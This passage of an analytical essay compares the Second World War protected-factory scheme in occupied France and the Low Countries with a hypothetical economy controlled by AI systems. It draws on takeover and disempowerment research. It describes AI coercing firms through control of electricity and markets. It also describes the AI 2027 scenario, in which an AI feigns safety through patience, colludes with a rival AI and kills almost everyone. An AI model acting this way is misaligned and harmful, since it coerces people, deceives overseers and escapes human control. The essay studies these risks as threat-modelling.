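Relative to population, evasion was roughly four times as common in Belgium, which had about a fifth as many people as France. The draft also took a larger share of Belgians, about 2.3 per cent of the population against 1.5 per cent in France. Vichy's cooperation may have made French workers more obedient, but it did not lead to a proportionally heavier draft than in Belgium. Belgian employers had the clearest common policy of the three countries, but this did not prevent the heavier losses. They had offered production in return for protection since 1940, but the Germans made them no binding promise until late 1943.

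France's contribution to the scheme was probably greatest at the start. If the minutes published by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal are right, the idea came out of Speer's talk with Bichelonne. Speer had no Belgian or Dutch minister to talk to, but once the scheme existed he could extend it by letter, and the German authorities in Brussels and The Hague had already created the threat. A collaborating government seems to have helped design and widen the scheme, but not to have been necessary.

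Protection also attracted workers in countries without such a government. Before Speer had promised anything, Belgians took jobs on the Atlantic Wall and Dutchmen obtained papers certifying that their employers needed them. These cases show what workers would do to stay out of Germany, but not how many moved into protected factories or whether firms took German orders to get certificates. To answer those questions, historians would need applications and staff lists like those that partly survive for France.

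Protection also had to last longer in the Netherlands. Allied troops freed most of France and Belgium by early September 1944, when Speer's protection was less than a year old, but much of the Netherlands remained occupied until May 1945. Spoerer estimates that 450,000 to 500,000 Dutch people worked in Germany during the war, and that the Germans deported about 140,000 of them from the autumn of 1944 onwards, including 50,000 men from Rotterdam in two days. If certificates still gave any protection, there should have been far more workers from protected plants among the men left in Rotterdam than among those deported.

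## Whether self-protection could bind firms to an AI-controlled economy

Speer extended protected factories to countries without a collaborating government because the scheme mainly needed a threat that people feared and a way for firms to escape it. In principle, a controller that wasn't a state could use the same combination. Suppose that AI systems decided which firms received orders, energy, computing power and access to markets, that no human authority could overrule them, and that firms survived by supplying them. A manager who disliked this arrangement might still accept it to keep her staff safe and paid.

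This scenario is hypothetical. Firms already depend on AI for some work, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) collects examples. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. A firm that has dismissed its support staff can't easily do without the system that replaced them. But people still own and run the companies that sell these systems, and depending on a supplier is very different from depending on an AI that rations electricity.

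### What has been written about it

Some researchers think control could pass to AI without anything like an invasion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reviews several such scenarios, including the "gradual disempowerment" that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. In their account, AI systems surpass human experts in one field after another, replacing workers and then the people who make economic decisions. After similar changes in culture and politics, institutions no longer serve human interests and the process is effectively irreversible.

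Firms could help bring about an AI-controlled economy for ordinary commercial reasons. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that it becomes rational for a firm to deploy AI without verifying its work, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk of a catastrophe. Using a second AI system to check the first gives false confidence, since both may have the same blind spots. The result is a "Hollow Economy", with much measured activity and little real human control. According to the paper, shared verification systems and properly priced liability could prevent this.

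No published work seems to compare protected factories with an AI-controlled economy. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, includes the British colonisation of Australia, in which settlers seized land and devastated the Aboriginal population. Occupied France is a more relevant analogy than colonial Australia if the AI in control seeks labour rather than territory.

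*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) comes closest to addressing this question. It models why people threatened by AI fail to unite against it, and draws on military history from Napoleon to the North African campaign of the Second World War. It uses "collaborationist" for someone who expects to benefit if AI replaces people. A manager who accepts orders so as to protect her staff doesn't fit that definition, because she may expect to be worse off in the end if AI replaces people. The comparison with France below is therefore speculative, and combines the wartime evidence with AI research on other questions.

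### Why a manager might accept

In France, each employer who took German orders to save his staff from the labour draft made it harder for his neighbours to refuse. An AI-controlled market could have a similar effect. A hypothetical machine shop has annual sales of 10 million euros, split equally among 20 customers, and needs sales of 8 million to keep all its workers. AI systems run a separate market with a guaranteed electricity supply, and its members may trade only with each other.

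The shop can lose four customers to that market and carry on. When a fifth leaves, its sales fall to 7.5 million, and the manager must either join the market or lay off workers. If she joins, her own suppliers lose a customer and come closer to the same choice. These managers can all join to protect their workers without approving of AI rule.

They might go ahead even if they could all see where it was leading. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a failure of this kind, in which a number of identical firms (N) each decide how many workers to replace with AI. Replacing a worker saves the firm an amount s. But the worker then has less to spend, which costs the firms ℓ in lost sales between them. The firm that dismissed him bears only its share of that loss, ℓ/N. Each job is also harder to automate than the last, at a rate set by k. The two results are:

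- share of jobs each firm automates: (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k
- share that would maximise the firms' combined profits: (s − ℓ) ÷ k

In one of the paper's illustrations, AI does a job for 30 per cent of the wage, and each dismissal costs the industry 35 per cent of a wage in lost sales. A very large number of competing firms would then automate twice as many jobs as is best for them collectively, provided the share of jobs automated lies between 0 and 1 in both cases. By the same formulas, two firms would automate one and a half times as many as is best for them collectively.

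Agreements to hold back don't last in this model, because every firm does better by automating more, whatever the others do. A pact among managers to refuse AI orders could break down for the same reason. French employers faced a version of this problem, since a firm that took German orders suffered only a tiny part of the harm if those orders prolonged the war. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on automation, among the policies they consider, fully solves the problem. Governments might be unable to collect that tax if no human authority could overrule the AI systems.

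But in the model's basic version, a firm's best choice stays the same however many rivals automate, so there is no snowball effect like the one in the machine-shop example. Pressure builds from one firm to the next only if those that refuse lose something each time another accepts, such as customers, staff or a share of the electricity.

Park and Tegmark's model helps to explain why a manager who wants people to stay in control might still refuse to join the resistance. Joining a united movement costs each member c. If the movement wins, each member gains b in every later period, discounted at a rate r. Unity raises the chance of winning from q₀ to q₁, and a member will refuse to unite if:

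(q₁ − q₀) × b ÷ [c × (eʳ − 1)] < 1

Suppose victory, after discounting, is worth five times what a manager would lose by joining. She joins if unity raises the chance of winning by at least 20 percentage points. If joining also puts her staff at risk, she has more to lose. If victory is then worth only twice that loss, she needs an improvement of at least 50 points. Park and Tegmark assume that the movement can unite only if everyone agrees, so in their model one such manager is enough to stop it from uniting.

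### If AI can replace the workers

Germany offered protection because it was short of labour. An AI system that could do the same work without people would have much less reason to offer it, and this is probably the most serious objection to the comparison.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful states and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten those in power. French metalworkers had some leverage of both kinds. Germany needed their skills, and if it pushed them too hard, they ran away and some joined the Resistance. AI that could do any job would remove the first kind of leverage, and Drago and Laine expect better surveillance and cheap drones to weaken the second.

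The Intelligence Curse compares this future with oil states, whose rulers can grow rich without a productive population. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income slightly above 8,000 dollars per head a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research the paper cites, found that threats of revolt pushed most of the Gulf monarchies, Oman above all, into building welfare states. But rulers can withdraw such concessions once the threat has gone.

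Drago and Laine are mainly concerned with people who control AI. Extending their argument to AI systems that control themselves doesn't obviously improve the outlook for workers, because a human ruler might at least feel some loyalty to other people.

A French firm needed workers to fill German orders, so saving the business usually meant saving the staff. A firm that supplied an AI-run market might fill its orders more cheaply by replacing its staff, as the layoffs at Block and Salesforce suggest, and its owner could then save the business by cutting jobs. Self-protection would still tie owners to the controller, but a manager who had accepted orders for her workers' sake would be under constant pressure to dismiss them.

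The controller might not need human firms either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how people and AI agents sort themselves into firms, allows AI agents to work directly with one another in their own organisations. Earlier machines always had to operate inside a human firm. Germany had been short of managers as well as workers. An AI controller would have no such shortage, so managers like those who struck the bargain in 1943 might be among the first people it could do without.

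Nobody knows how completely or how soon AI will replace workers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that forecasts diverge sharply because they depend on several uncertain things, including how fast AI progresses, how quickly firms adopt it and how well workers adapt. *Organizing Intelligence* also offers reasons why AI ability could improve rapidly while the economy changes fairly little. The objection from replaceable labour is therefore strongest for a late stage of the scenario, and there could be an earlier stage in which it doesn't apply.

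### While AI still needs human hands

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to master office work before physical work. *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, describes a first phase of "AI-directed human labour". Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch them and advise them in real time. The same systems plan whole factories and coordinate large projects.

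Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. More productive workers would double it and better-run organisations would triple it. It would double again as people whose office work was no longer useful moved into manual jobs. (These factors multiply to twelve, which they round down.)

This phase is much more like the French case, because the controller needs people to make things. But the last of the three factors is a problem for the workers. If enough people moved from offices to factories to double the manual workforce, AI would need labour in general, but each worker would be easy to replace. Davidson and Hadshar are unsure whether manual wages would rise. Germany in 1943 was in the opposite position, because the army kept taking men out of its factories.

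A controller might also get the workers it needed without threatening anyone. In the darker of the two endings of AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario, America and China create special economic zones with AI as central planner. Enormous salaries and shares in the companies attract many workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere. The AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of building the factories. These workers are more like the Frenchmen who volunteered to work in Germany before 1942 than the men who took refuge in protected factories. Germany turned to compulsion when too few people volunteered, but an AI controller might not need to if it paid enough.

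In AI 2027, people mostly help AI gain power because they trust it or profit from it. Officials take its advice because the advice is good, generals give it weapons because they fear a rival country, and early investors become trillionaires. The scenario largely leaves out managers who help reluctantly to protect their staff. The French case suggests that such scenarios should include these managers, since an AI could recruit them even if people distrusted it.

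How long AI would need human hands is uncertain, but AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* suggests it might not be long. Robot hands are already fairly good, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. These machines lacked cheap, competent control, which AI could supply.

Building enough robots would still take time. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with plentiful AI labour a doubling might at first take about a year. A thousandfold increase would take ten years at that pace, or just under five and a half if the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, which is within their range. Both periods are longer than the German occupation of France, so even a temporary bargain of this sort could matter to a great many people.

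Workers in an AI-controlled economy would themselves shorten the period in which they could bargain, because each order their firm completed could make them less useful to the AI. In AI 2027, workers build the factories that are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. A year later, only a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. French workers who made parts for Germany may have prolonged the war, but that work didn't make them less useful to Speer.

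Workers have more leverage while firms still need them, which is a reason to bargain early. Park and Tegmark describe how the Writers Guild of America's 146-day strike in 2023 won significant protections against AI while the studios still needed writers. Justine Bateman, a guild member and AI consultant, warned at the time that the unions would not be in such a strong position again.

### The conditions compared

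The French scheme depended on several conditions, and an AI-controlled economy might meet some of them only temporarily. The last two columns of the table are conjecture.

| Condition | Protected factories, 1943–44 | AI that needs human hands | AI with enough robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible threat | Deportation, though evasion was growing | Loss of energy, orders or income | The same, and possibly force |
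| Exemption tied to output | 70 per cent of output for Germany, loosely applied | Possible, with close monitoring | Little human output left to reward |
| Promise that firms could trust | Largely kept, for less than a year | Believable while the need lasts | Nothing to back it |
| Scarce labour | Yes | For physical work, perhaps | No |
| Expected end to the rule | Allied victory | Unclear | Hard to see |

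A credible threat may be the easiest of these conditions for an AI controller to meet. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) judged that AI systems could not yet physically coerce people, but expected advances in robotics to change that. It singled out finance as a field where they could credibly threaten serious harm. A controller of the economy might not need violence. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes how companies that control an essential service can extract concessions by threatening to lock people out. If job advertisements move online, the company that runs the site can demand more personal data from anyone who wants to see them. An AI system that controlled the electricity supply could demand much more. But losing electricity or customers is a milder threat than deportation, and a manager might risk it for longer.

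AI could also enforce an output rule much more strictly than the Germans did. Cameras and microphones on every worker would make the kind of stalling that went on at Peugeot much harder. An AI-run exemption might extract more work than Speer's did and shelter fewer people who weren't producing.

Whether firms could trust an AI system to keep its bargains is harder to judge. Speer largely kept his word, as far as the evidence goes, but he also needed the goods. An AI system that wasn't yet strong enough to manage alone would have a similar reason to honour its bargains, and firms could reasonably rely on it for a while. But managers would find it hard to know when that reason had gone, and years of kept promises would be little help in predicting the next year. In AI 2027, the final system waits unusually long before it turns on people, because waiting makes success more certain, and most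 people take its patience as proof that it is safe.

Rivalry between AI systems might make the promise safer to rely on. French officials and workers exploited the division between Speer and Sauckel, and competing AI systems might similarly bid for human labour, or at least expose one another's plans. But in the AI 2027 scenario, the American and Chinese systems strike a deal at humanity's expense and jointly design a successor that has no rival.

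### Resistance and the expected end of the rule

Jedlička would object that this discussion makes firms too passive. He criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that each change reinforces the last and that no organised opposition slows or reverses it. People interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and fight back, so in his view the future could branch or change direction suddenly. The French draft broke down within a few months, largely because people stopped obeying, which supports his view.

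But some of that resistance helped Speer, because men who refused to go to Germany could take jobs in protected factories. Others could hide on farms. People resisting an AI-controlled economy would also need somewhere to go, such as firms with their own power supply and enough human customers. Without such places, refusing one demand from the controller might only push people into another part of its economy.

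French firms could also expect the occupation to end, and by 1943 many were hedging against an Allied victory. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what firms would do under a regime that looked permanent. With no liberation to wait for, a manager might resist harder at the start because she couldn't undo her decision later, or she might try harder to make herself useful to the regime. The summer of 1940, when Germany seemed to have won, is probably a better guide than 1943. It isn't encouraging, since some leaders of large French firms sought partnership with Germany long before anyone threatened to deport their workers.

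Whether AI rule looked permanent would depend partly on what people believed about one another. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. Firms could likewise abandon the human economy for the AI-run market because each expected the others to. The belief that others would stay could also sustain itself. The manager of the machine shop can afford to refuse as long as she expects sixteen of her twenty customers to stay, and each of them may be making the same calculation about her.
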